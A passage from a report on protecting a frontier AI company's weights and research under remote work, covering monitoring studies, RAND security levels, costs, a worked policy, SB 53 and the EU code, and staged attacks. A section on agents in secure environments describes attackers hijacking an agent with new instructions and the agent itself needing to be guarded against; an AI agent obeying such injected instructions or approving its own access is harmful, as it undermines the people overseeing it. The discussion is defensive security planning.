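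*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2023) tested whether monitoring makes employees more likely to break rules. Thiel and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking. They then gave 200 others a task with a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that people feel less responsible for their own conduct when they are watched, and found that the effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated.

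By contrast, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) reported benefits from monitoring staff. It compared 392 American restaurants before and after they installed, at different times, software to detect theft by waiting staff. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from the same people behaving differently rather than from dismissals.

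These results are compatible because the restaurant software monitored the till for one kind of wrongdoing that everyone agreed was wrong, while much of the other monitoring measured people's general activity. None of the studies tested AI researchers or professional spies, and a small change in mood won't deter a spy. For ordinary staff, though, the evidence favours narrow monitoring with an obvious purpose, and gives no reason to expect that recording screens or keystrokes improves work.

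### Less intrusive designs

The company can monitor the systems that hold its secrets instead of the people who use them. Servers that store weights can flag every large read, and code repositories can flag an account that starts copying projects it has never opened. RAND's ISL3 measures include such monitoring, with an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several restricted areas into one place. This catches intruders as well as insiders and doesn't require anyone to read private messages. Ding would have been hard to catch this way because he had permission to see the documents and copied them over a year, so the company also needs to block uploads to personal accounts.

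Staff also need a way to do personal things outside the company's monitoring. If the company provides a dedicated work laptop and bans private use of it, its EDR software will record much less about employees' private and family lives. The ban is fair only if staff can realistically follow it, so the company may need to let them keep a private phone on their desks and use it during work hours for things like calling a doctor. If staff read work email on their own phones, the company can limit its control to a separate work profile, which it can wipe without seeing their personal photos.

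Analysts can work with alerts that show a number instead of a name, and close most of them from the metadata. Before searching a particular person's files or messages, they should need approval from someone outside the security team, such as a privacy lawyer, who checks the reason and limits the search. If 5% of the 1,250 false alarms led to a request, the reviewer would have about 62 a year, or a little more than one a week. In an emergency, the team could cut off the account and the laptop immediately and ask afterwards for permission to read the contents. The review should cover the analysts too, because someone who can read every employee's messages is a tempting target for a spy.

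The company can apply the same principle to how long it keeps its logs. It can quickly delete lists of every website an employee visited, which reveal a great deal about the person's life and are seldom useful after a few weeks. Records of files sent to private accounts are much less intrusive, and the Ding case suggests keeping them for at least two years. The company can let analysts search these records only when they have a case open. Even under this policy, Google would have needed an investigator to ask for the older records on 8 December.

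## What the restrictions cost in research and recruitment

Slower research, or losing the people who do it, would hurt a frontier AI company more than paying for laptops, guards and monitoring software. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders in a post quoted by AsiaOne: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." DePue was describing what competition pushes leaders to do. The OpenAI staff who complained about security thought this was the wrong choice, arguing that foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. The two employees who asked for closer monitoring of new models during tests told *The New York Times* that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

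Brockman, OpenAI's president, now also writes that organisations need to improve their defences with "unprecedented speed". OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people took part in the company's recent security sprint. If the sprint lasted two weeks, it took about 11 person-years, so the company has accepted some delay to its other work. A rule that keeps researchers from using a system at home lasts longer than a sprint and affects them every week.

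Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. They expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to noticeably limit how people work, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation operates. These are expert judgements, and the best measurements come from ordinary companies that changed where their staff worked.

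### Resignations and lost candidates

The strongest evidence on office rules is an experiment at Trip.com, a Chinese online travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) followed 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance from August 2021 to January 2022. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in five days a week. In the office group, 7.2% quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. Among people who commuted more than 90 minutes a day, the figures were 6.0% and 2.9%, but this subgroup was small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Managers quit at about the same rate in both groups.

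For a company with 300 researchers, a 2.4-percentage-point difference means about seven extra resignations every six months, though the experiment's margin of error is wide and the true number could be anywhere from almost none to 14. People Matters' *Hybrid work wins* cites an estimate that each resignation costs a firm at least half the employee's annual salary, or about $30,000 at Trip.com. If an AI researcher earns $1 million a year, seven extra resignations every six months would cost at least $7 million a year.

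Resignations are also a security problem. A researcher who leaves for a competitor can't take the weights but still remembers how the company trains its models. A rule meant to protect algorithmic insights could therefore cause more leaks than it prevents if it drives enough researchers to competitors.

An AI company could have more or fewer resignations than Trip.com. Trip.com's experiment gave people home days they hadn't had before, whereas a new on-site-only rule would take home days away from people who may have chosen where to live because they had them. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) cites a survey which found that Americans lived an average of 27 miles from their workplace in 2024, nearly three times as far as in 2019. But AI researchers may be reluctant to give up their shares, computing power and colleagues. Resigning also achieves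 little if every rival has the same rule, so a restriction adopted by all the frontier companies would cause fewer resignations at each. The British Psychological Society's *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers* warns against generalising from one trial at one digital company.

Ordinary return-to-office orders may also be a poor guide, because staff often ignore them. At the large American online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, engineers came in 0.6 days a week when the company encouraged two, and 1.9 days when it asked for three. Researchers can't ignore a rule this way if the system blocks every connection from outside the building. This makes the security benefit more reliable, but it also makes the pressure on anyone who lives far away harder to avoid.

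The company also loses candidates who never apply. Engineers whom the retailer allowed to stay permanently remote lived an average of 123 miles from its nearest office, so most of them would have had to move for an on-site job. If a quarter of the people an AI company wants would refuse to move, it would have to go down to about the thirteenth name on its list to fill ten posts. That hardly matters if the candidates are about equally good, but it could matter a great deal if two or three are far better than the rest.

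### Whether people do better work together

An on-site rule could also improve research, which would offset some of its disadvantages. In Trip.com's trial, employees who could work from home and those who could not did not differ measurably in performance reviews or promotions over two years, or in the lines of code that 653 engineers wrote. The two-year result is weakened because Trip.com extended home working to everyone after the trial, so only the first of the four half-yearly reviews covers a period when the groups were working differently.

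Emanuel and colleagues found that sitting together matters, mostly for beginners. They used data from 2019 to 2024 on engineers at the retailer, where colleagues review each piece of code before it goes live. Some teams sat in one building, and others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams in one building lost more closeness than the split teams, so comparing how the two groups changed separates the effect of sitting together from other effects of the pandemic. Losing that closeness cut the comments engineers received on their code by 18.3%.

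After the retailer began asking for three office days a week, engineers whose whole team was based in one city were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those on scattered teams. This is a large difference, since such bugs occurred in about 3.5% of code changes. The improvement was mainly among young or recently hired engineers. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat with their teams, probably because they spent more time helping others. Overall, engineers on single-city teams finished 11.7% fewer pieces of code a month.

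These results are more consistent with Trip.com's than they appear. Trip.com's staff had an average tenure of 6.4 years, compared with 1.4 years for the retailer's engineers before the closures. Emanuel and colleagues found no detectable effect on feedback among engineers who were neither young nor new. Trip.com's hybrid staff also shared the same three office days, so they still met regularly. An AI company should expect office work to benefit new graduates more than senior researchers. The benefit may also have shrunk since the retailer's data ended in mid-2024, because beginners can now get some of that feedback from AI tools.

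The findings about distance matter more for the layout of a secure site. Teams split by a ten-minute walk exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. Having even one teammate in another building reduced feedback among those who still sat together by 14.5%, because the whole team tended to move its meetings online. If a company runs experiments on the weights in an isolated room in a separate building, and sends two members of each team there, it could lose much of the benefit of having everyone on site. It would do better to move whole teams or put the room next to their desks.

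### Exchange between teams

Remote work also affects how much people talk to colleagues outside their own teams. Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, compared Microsoft employees who had worked from home before the pandemic with those the company sent home in March 2020. Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about 25%. The sample was about 61,000 American employees, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* The study ends in June 2020, so it can't show whether employees later adapted, and it measured contact between groups rather than the quality of their work.

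Security rules can be designed to have the same effect. Compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into areas and giving people access only to their own, is the main principle behind RAND's protections for insights. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A strict policy that requires on-site work probably increases chance conversations, but its compartments stop people from discussing their research during those conversations.

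Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, strictly controlled its boundary but allowed much discussion inside. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where they could hear about one another's problems. The laboratory tested a bomb a little over two years after it opened, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the design. One case can't show how much stricter limits on internal discussion would have slowed the work, or how much less Fuchs would have learned.

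The evidence on whether distance between collaborators reduces new ideas is mixed. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu) analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. It counted work as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier research it built on. The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap came from differences in field, period, team size and the people involved. After adjusting for these, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%.

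The working paper *Disrupting science* reaches the opposite conclusion for recent years. According to University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, remote teams have been more likely than single-site teams to produce breakthroughs since 2010. The paper compares teams' publications before and after their members moved apart, which should remove some of the other differences between local and remote teams. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) dispute the disruption index that Lin and colleagues used, arguing that "citation inflation" distorts it.

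In this research, "remote" means that team members were in different cities, not that they worked from home. They may all have gone to an office every day. If a company has offices in San Francisco and London, an on-site-only rule would not bring together teams split between the two unless people moved. Lin and colleagues found that the same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of the papers they wrote with local teams but only 51% of those they wrote with remote teams. If that applies to AI, a company loses least by having people plan a project together in one place and then letting them run the experiments from elsewhere. But the most valuable insights come up in the planning meetings, so those meetings need the most protection wherever they happen.

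### Small delays

The daily irritations are easier to count. The table uses assumed figures for a company with 300 researchers who each work 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year.

| Source of the cost | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting | Two more office days a week, with 90 minutes of travel each day | 39,600, mostly the staff's own time |
| Slower tools | Ten minutes lost per person each working day | 11,000 |
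| Waiting for approvals | Two requests per person each week, with 24 minutes lost on each | 10,560 |
| Checking those requests | Five minutes each | 2,200 |

Commuting takes the most hours, but it affects the company mainly through resignations and higher salaries. The other three rows add up to 23,760 hours, or 4.5% of the researchers' working time. More than half of that comes from approvals, and most of the approval time is waiting rather than checking. A company that answers requests within minutes could save far more than it spends on extra approvers. It could also stop requiring approval for small, harmless requests. If 300 people each make two requests a week, that adds up to 26,400 a year, and an approver who handles that many will probably stop reading them closely.

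When a training run fails at night, the idle chips cost far more than the staff time. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If nobody can connect from home and the on-call engineer takes 45 minutes to drive in, the delay costs $150,000. Twelve such failures a year would cost $1.8 million. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes at least nine employees, who would cost $4.5 million a year at $500,000 each. Having engineers drive in is therefore cheaper unless the company expects more than about 30 such failures a year. This counts only failures that need a person, since software can restart many runs without one.

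### When the risk of theft justifies the delay

The usual reply to complaints about lost speed is that theft costs a company its lead too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked insights could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. How strong that reply is depends on how likely a theft is. Suppose that a restriction slows research by a fraction s, that p is the chance per year of a serious theft without it, that it would prevent a fraction r of such thefts, and that each theft costs the company L months of its lead. The restriction pays for itself if

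p × r × L > 12 × s

A 5% slowdown, for example, means 0.6 months less progress a year. The table assumes that a restriction would prevent half of all thefts and shows how likely theft must be for the restriction to break even.

| Slowdown in research | Theft costs 3 months of lead | Theft costs 6 months | Theft costs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% a year | 4% a year | 2% a year |
| 5% | 40% a year | 20% a year | 10% a year |
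| 15% | Never breaks even | 60% a year | 30% a year |

Two experts who agree on a 5% slowdown and a six-month loss can still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the yearly chance of theft at 5% and the other at 30%. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer. Differing estimates of the risk of theft may explain much of the disagreement among RAND's experts.

The comparison also depends on how many people a restriction affects and whether it blocks the most likely route for theft. Requiring staff to be on site to copy the weights affects about 20 people, who seldom need to do it. If that slows research by 0.1%, and the other figures stay the same, it breaks even at a theft risk of 0.4% a year. Banning all remote work on insights affects almost everyone, and wouldn't stop a researcher from being bribed or from revealing too much at a conference. If the ban slowed research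 by 5% and prevented only one theft in ten, it would break even only if a theft were certain every year. An AI company can therefore reasonably be very strict about copying weights while letting people discuss and plan research from home.

Months of lead are a crude way to compare slower research with theft, because the two do different kinds of damage. At the pace RAND reports for 2012 to 2023, better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year. If research goes 5% slower, the yearly gain is 3^0.95, or about 2.84 times instead of three. Making up that difference would be expensive but possible, since the company would need roughly 6% more chips. If a rival whose algorithms are six months behind steals the company's insights, it gains as much as it would from 1.7 times its present computing power (the square root of three). But theft directly helps only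 the thief, whereas slower research sets the company back against every competitor.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give a company an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Protecting a training trick that rivals will probably discover next month doesn't justify making 300 people work differently.

The formula leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. If criminals or a hostile government use stolen weights to attack hospitals or design weapons, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in the company's security. A company that protects only its own lead will therefore choose less security than the public would want. Governments have a good reason to ask for stronger protection, especially of weights, and perhaps to help pay for it.

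### Sending agents in instead of people

AI agents that work inside the protected environment could make these restrictions less of a burden. This argument rests on how such a system might work, not on measurements. A researcher at home would describe an experiment, and an agent there would write the code, run it, fix any errors and send back a chart. The researcher wouldn't need a session that could read the weights. The company could then let fewer people run experiments with capped output than the 100 that RAND's SL3 rules permit. If a run failed at night, an agent could also start diagnosing it while the engineer was still driving in.

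OpenAI's use of its own models for security work suggests that agents can make that work cheaper. It is weaker evidence that agents can replace researchers' direct access, because research often involves looking at unexpected results and deciding what to try next.

Agents would do much less to protect insights. A useful report of an experiment includes which method worked, and that may be what a spy wants. An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop could read the report and give the agent new instructions. The company would have to limit what the agent may do no matter who is asking, keep the cap on its output, and never let it approve its own requests. It would also have to guard against the agent itself, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

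As agents get faster, waiting for approval would also take up a larger share of the time each task takes. If a task takes a person eight hours, a four-hour wait for approval makes it 50% longer. If an agent can do it in one hour, the same wait makes it five times as long. Companies will then be tempted to drop the approvals or let another AI system give them. Automatic approval may be good enough for a small experiment whose output is already capped. The wait is worth keeping for copying the weights, because one mistaken approval could lead to the loss of the whole model.

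## Writing and testing a remote-work policy: a worked example

The company in this example, its costs and its targets are invented. It trains frontier models and employs 2,000 people. Of these, 1,500 work in jobs such as sales, support and finance and never handle model weights or sensitive research, 450 work on sensitive research, and 50 can administer the systems that hold the weights. Everyone may work from home, but the company has no written rules about what they may do there.

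### Who can reach what

The company starts by listing what it has to protect: the weights, the research code and notes, and the systems that control access, such as the login service and the device-management software. It then checks which accounts can open each item. Job titles are a poor guide to this, because staff who never touch research may still be able to read it in an open chat channel or a shared repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools might also show people material they have no permission to open. The check has to include contractors, AI agents and accounts that belong to software.

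This check usually finds people in the wrong group. A help desk worker who can reset an administrator's login can log in as that administrator. The company takes this power away from the help desk and requires two administrators to do these resets together in person.

Next, the company reduces how much each person can access. Only 20 of the 50 administrators keep permission to copy weights, which is the maximum under RAND's SL3 rules. The other 30 run the servers but cannot read what is on them. At most 100 of the 450 researchers may run experiments on the weights, and the output of those experiments is capped. The company also divides research into nine projects of about 50 people, so one infected laptop no longer exposes all the research.

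Permissions can also last for less time. RAND's ISL3 list includes just-in-time privileged access, which gives administrators special rights only when they need them. Fifty people with permanent rights create 438,000 hours of exposure a year. If 20 people each hold the rights for four hours a week, 48 weeks a year, the total is 3,840 hours, less than 1% of that. A password stolen between sessions is then much less useful, though malware on an administrator's machine can still wait for the next session.

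### Which attacker to resist

The company decides to resist crime syndicates and ordinary insiders, which is level 3 on RAND's scales. It has less choice here than it might seem. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must name the attackers they intend to stop, and the list must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The security part of the code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is almost exactly RAND's level 3. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

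Because AI tools have probably strengthened such attackers, the company adds two stricter measures that affect few people. Administrators can copy weights only on site, and any change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect only after 24 hours.

### The three groups

| | General staff (1,500) | Researchers (450) | Administrators (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can reach | Email, business systems, models through an interface | Code and notes for their own project; some run capped experiments | Logins, device management, weight storage |
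| Device | Managed laptop with limited private use; work email on a personal phone | Managed laptop and phone with no private use | The same, plus a separate machine for administration |
| Permitted location | Home, office or hotel | Home or office; unrestricted experiments in an isolated room on site | Ordinary work at home; copying weights and changing access rules on site |
| Monitoring | Malware detection (EDR) | EDR, blocked uploads to private accounts, alerts for unusual copying | The same, plus recordings of administrative sessions |

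Everyone logs in with a hardware key, and work systems block devices the company doesn't manage. The only exception is that general staff can use work email on their own phones, inside a separate work profile. Researchers get company phones because their chat messages can contain algorithmic insights.

Before the policy starts, the company gives all staff a short notice listing what it records about each group, who can see the records and how long it keeps them. The notice also lists what the company doesn't collect, such as webcam pictures and keystrokes. It helps the company comply with privacy laws in several places where it has staff. The notice can leave out the thresholds that trigger an alert, because disclosing them would mostly help a thief.

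### Travel, nights, contractors and exceptions

RAND's strict rules on international travel begin at ISL4, but a milder version is cheap. Researchers who go abroad take a loan laptop with no research code on it, and the company wipes it when they return. Administrators leave their second machine behind and lose their administrative access until they are back. Any administrative login from abroad then triggers an alarm, without anyone having to check whether the person is on holiday.

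At night, the engineer on call can read error messages from home, and two people together can shut down or restart a system. Anything more requires a trip to the office, and the help desk can't waive this rule even if a caller says the problem is urgent.

Contractors get company laptops and follow the rules of the group whose systems they use. Their accounts close automatically on the last day of the contract unless a manager renews them. No contractor joins the administrator group. An employee stays with any technician who comes to repair a server.

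Some exceptions will be reasonable, since a researcher may need a device that the management software doesn't support. Each exception lists one person, one reason and a substitute protection, and ends after 30 days. Someone outside the person's chain of managers has to approve it, even for the chief executive.

### What it costs

The estimate reuses the device prices assumed earlier, including $750 a year per person for support on restricted laptops. A researcher's hour costs $500 and an administrator's $150, and everyone works 220 days a year.

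| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops for general staff | 1,500 at $700 | $1,050,000 |
| Restricted laptops | 500 at $1,450 | $725,000 |
| Separate administration machines | 50 at $700 | $35,000 |
| Company phones | 500 at $300 | $150,000 |
| Hardware keys | 2,000 pairs at $60, replaced every four years | $30,000 |
| Loan laptops for travel | 30 at $700 | $21,000 |
| Security analysts | Six at $250,000, so that one is always on duty | $1,500,000 |
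| Isolated room | Five guards and upkeep | $600,000 |
| Staged attacks | Two large exercises at $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Administrators' lost time | Ten minutes a day each | $275,000 |
| Researchers' lost time | Five minutes a day each | $4,125,000 |
| Total | | $8,811,000 |

The total is about $4,400 per employee. A company that gave everyone an ordinary managed laptop would already spend $1.4 million of the total, so the policy adds about $7.4 million.

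Lost time makes up half the cost and is the least certain part of the estimate. If researchers lost 15 minutes a day instead of five, the total would rise to about $17 million. The company should therefore measure the delays before debating laptop prices. Saving every researcher two minutes a day on logins or approvals would save about $1.65 million a year, more than the cost of all the laptops for general staff.

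### If the attacker is a leading state

Little would change for the 1,500 general staff, apart from more warnings about strangers who want introductions to researchers. Nearly all the extra restrictions would apply to the other 500 employees.

RAND's level 4 rules, meant to defend against a state's standard operations, would end sensitive research at home and move the weights to a separate installation. They would also require two people to open the most sensitive research. If these rules slowed research by 5%, the lost time alone would be worth about $20 million a year, more than twice the cost of the whole level 3 plan. Defending against a state's top-priority operations would mean ending all remote work on insights, and the company would probably need the government's help with vetting and buildings.

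As a compromise, the company could aim for level 4 for the weights and stay at level 3 for insights, so that researchers can keep working from home. It would have to accept that a capable state could probably still learn how the company trains its models.

The company can't wait until it sees such an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing their buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now. The company could begin by choosing an office with room for a secure area, which is much cheaper than moving 450 people later.

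### What the law requires

| | California's SB 53 | Security part of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Companies that sign it |
| Main duty on weights | Publish and follow a framework describing how the company secures unreleased weights | Name the attackers to be resisted, and adopt the listed measures or equivalents |
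| Remote work | No mention | No mention |
| Staff devices | No mention | Covered by several general measures |
| Reporting a theft of weights | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Within five days |

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, lets the company choose its protections. The company's framework has to cover theft by insiders as well as outsiders, and the company may remove details from the published version to protect its security. Once the company publishes the framework, it has to comply with it and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If the framework says that all research happens on managed devices, a vice-president who does research on a private tablet could create a legal problem, so the company should promise only what it can enforce. If it later makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish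 the new version with its reasons.

The EU code is much more specific. It calls for multi-factor authentication, a register of every device and location that stores weights, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. The company must check at least every six months who and what can reach the weights. It must also do background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access.

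The worked plan meets most of this, but the company still has to add the register, the copying alerts and the background checks, and deal with the personal phones. The code calls for EDR or intrusion detection "on all networks and devices", which on a literal reading includes a salesperson's own phone with work email. The code allows alternatives that achieve the same aim, so the company could explain in its report to the EU's AI Office that the work profile holds only email and can be wiped. Under a stricter reading, the company would have to buy 1,500 more phones, for $450,000 a year.

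Signing the code is voluntary, and Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can comply with the EU's AI Act in another way. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. According to the Commission, the AI Office's powers over new models began on 2 August 2026, and its powers over models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 begin on 2 August 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

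Enforcement of the Act already covers security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, among other subjects. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models kept for internal use may also fall under the Act, so a company can't safely assume they are exempt.

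The code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is publicly available for download. This could let the company relax its protection of old models. SB 53 has no such exemption, so the company would still have to describe how it secures their unreleased weights.

Illinois has gone further by requiring large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The requirement is part of the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. Auditors will presumably want evidence that staff follow the rules, and the tests described below would provide some.

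Both SB 53 and the EU code focus on model weights, so a company could satisfy them and still let researchers discuss its best training methods on unprotected home computers.

### When a home device may be infected

Suppose a researcher finds malware on a home computer on a Saturday. The company's systems block that computer, but the researcher once saved a work password in its browser and used it to connect an AI assistant to a work account. The company takes five steps.

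1. It isolates the devices. The researcher disconnects the home computer from the internet but doesn't wipe it, since that would destroy evidence. The security team also cuts off the work laptop until it has checked whether the malware spread.
2. It disables the account and ends every session, including those of coding agents and connected apps. A new password alone might leave a stolen session token working, and ending the sessions alone would let a thief log in again with the old password.
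3. It replaces credentials, using a clean company device so that a keylogger can't record the new ones. This includes every key and password the account could read, whether or not there is any sign of theft. OpenAI replaced credentials this widely in May 2026.
4. It establishes what the account could reach, and what it opened, since the earliest date the infection could have begun. If the logs don't go back that far, the company assumes that the attacker read everything available to the account.
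5. It asks for written consent to examine the home computer. An outside specialist looks only for malware and work files, and gives the company only findings that concern its own systems.

The first two steps should take minutes, because the company can restore access if the alarm turns out to be false. The last step can wait until Monday. The company should promise not to punish a refusal, or the consent means little. If the researcher refuses, the company treats everything on the computer as stolen and continues its response.

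The company should also pay for a replacement computer and avoid blaming people who report problems quickly. A $1,500 computer costs less than two days of an analyst's work. If staff expect trouble for having saved a password, some will quietly wipe the machine instead of reporting the problem, and the company will lose both the evidence and the warning.

If the account could open the weights, the legal deadlines may also apply. The EU code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to stored weights as well as copying, and a reasonable suspicion can be enough to require a report. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under SB 53, the same theft would generally be reportable only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

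### Testing the policy

The EU code also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company with its permission. The company's testers try methods that have worked elsewhere. They phone the help desk pretending to be a locked-out researcher, replay a session token from another computer, offer developers a harmless package that is too new to install under the policy, and start copying a dummy weights file late on a Friday.

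A few failed attacks are weak evidence that the help desk is secure. Even if it refuses all 20 staged calls, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, because at that rate it would still have a 5% chance of refusing 20 in a row (0.86^20). The company should repeat the calls at different hours and record how long it takes for someone to report them.

Three other measures need no attackers.

| Measure | How to take it | Target |
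|---|---|---|
| Devices with current settings | Count devices that logged in this week, separately for each group | All administrators' devices within a day; 99% of the rest within a week |
| Time to revoke a session | Time from the decision until the last system rejects a test token | 15 minutes |
| Standing exceptions | Count those older than 30 days, and list who holds them | None for administrators; fewer than ten overall |

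The average across all laptops can understate the problem on those with sensitive access. If 20 of the 2,000 laptops lack the current settings, only 1% are out of date overall. But if all 20 belong to researchers and administrators, who often have unusual software, the rate among laptops with sensitive access is 4%.

Revoking a session token takes as long as the slowest system takes to reject it. A thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can copy 45 GB in an hour from a system without an egress limit, which is more than enough for years of research notes. A login service that ends sessions in a minute is therefore little help if the code repository accepts the old token until evening.

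### How such policies fail

Partial rollout, which left two of OpenAI's devices exposed, is the easiest failure to miss, because the device-management system reports only on devices enrolled in it. The company can find the gaps by comparing its inventory with the login records. The policy hasn't been applied to any computer that logs in but isn't in the inventory, or to any remote portal that accepts a password alone.

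An accurate list of exceptions to the policy will show whether senior staff are being exempted. The usual signs are the same few names every month, renewals without a new reason, and an assistant who logs in as the boss. Executives are among the worst people to exempt, since they can often read material from every project and their travel plans are easy to find. If the chief executive won't carry a loan laptop abroad, the company should either enforce the rule or change it for everyone.

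Workarounds are harder to see because staff do them outside the systems the company monitors. Some leave traces, such as files people email to themselves, shared accounts, or a research chat channel that goes quiet while the project carries on. A sudden fall in requests for the isolated room may mean people have found another way to run their experiments. The company will probably find more workarounds through an anonymous survey, especially if it asks which rule wastes the most time instead of who breaks the rules. When many people avoid the same rule, the company should first try to make the approved method faster. If approval for an experiment takes two days, researchers will keep looking for ways round it even if the company disciplines them.
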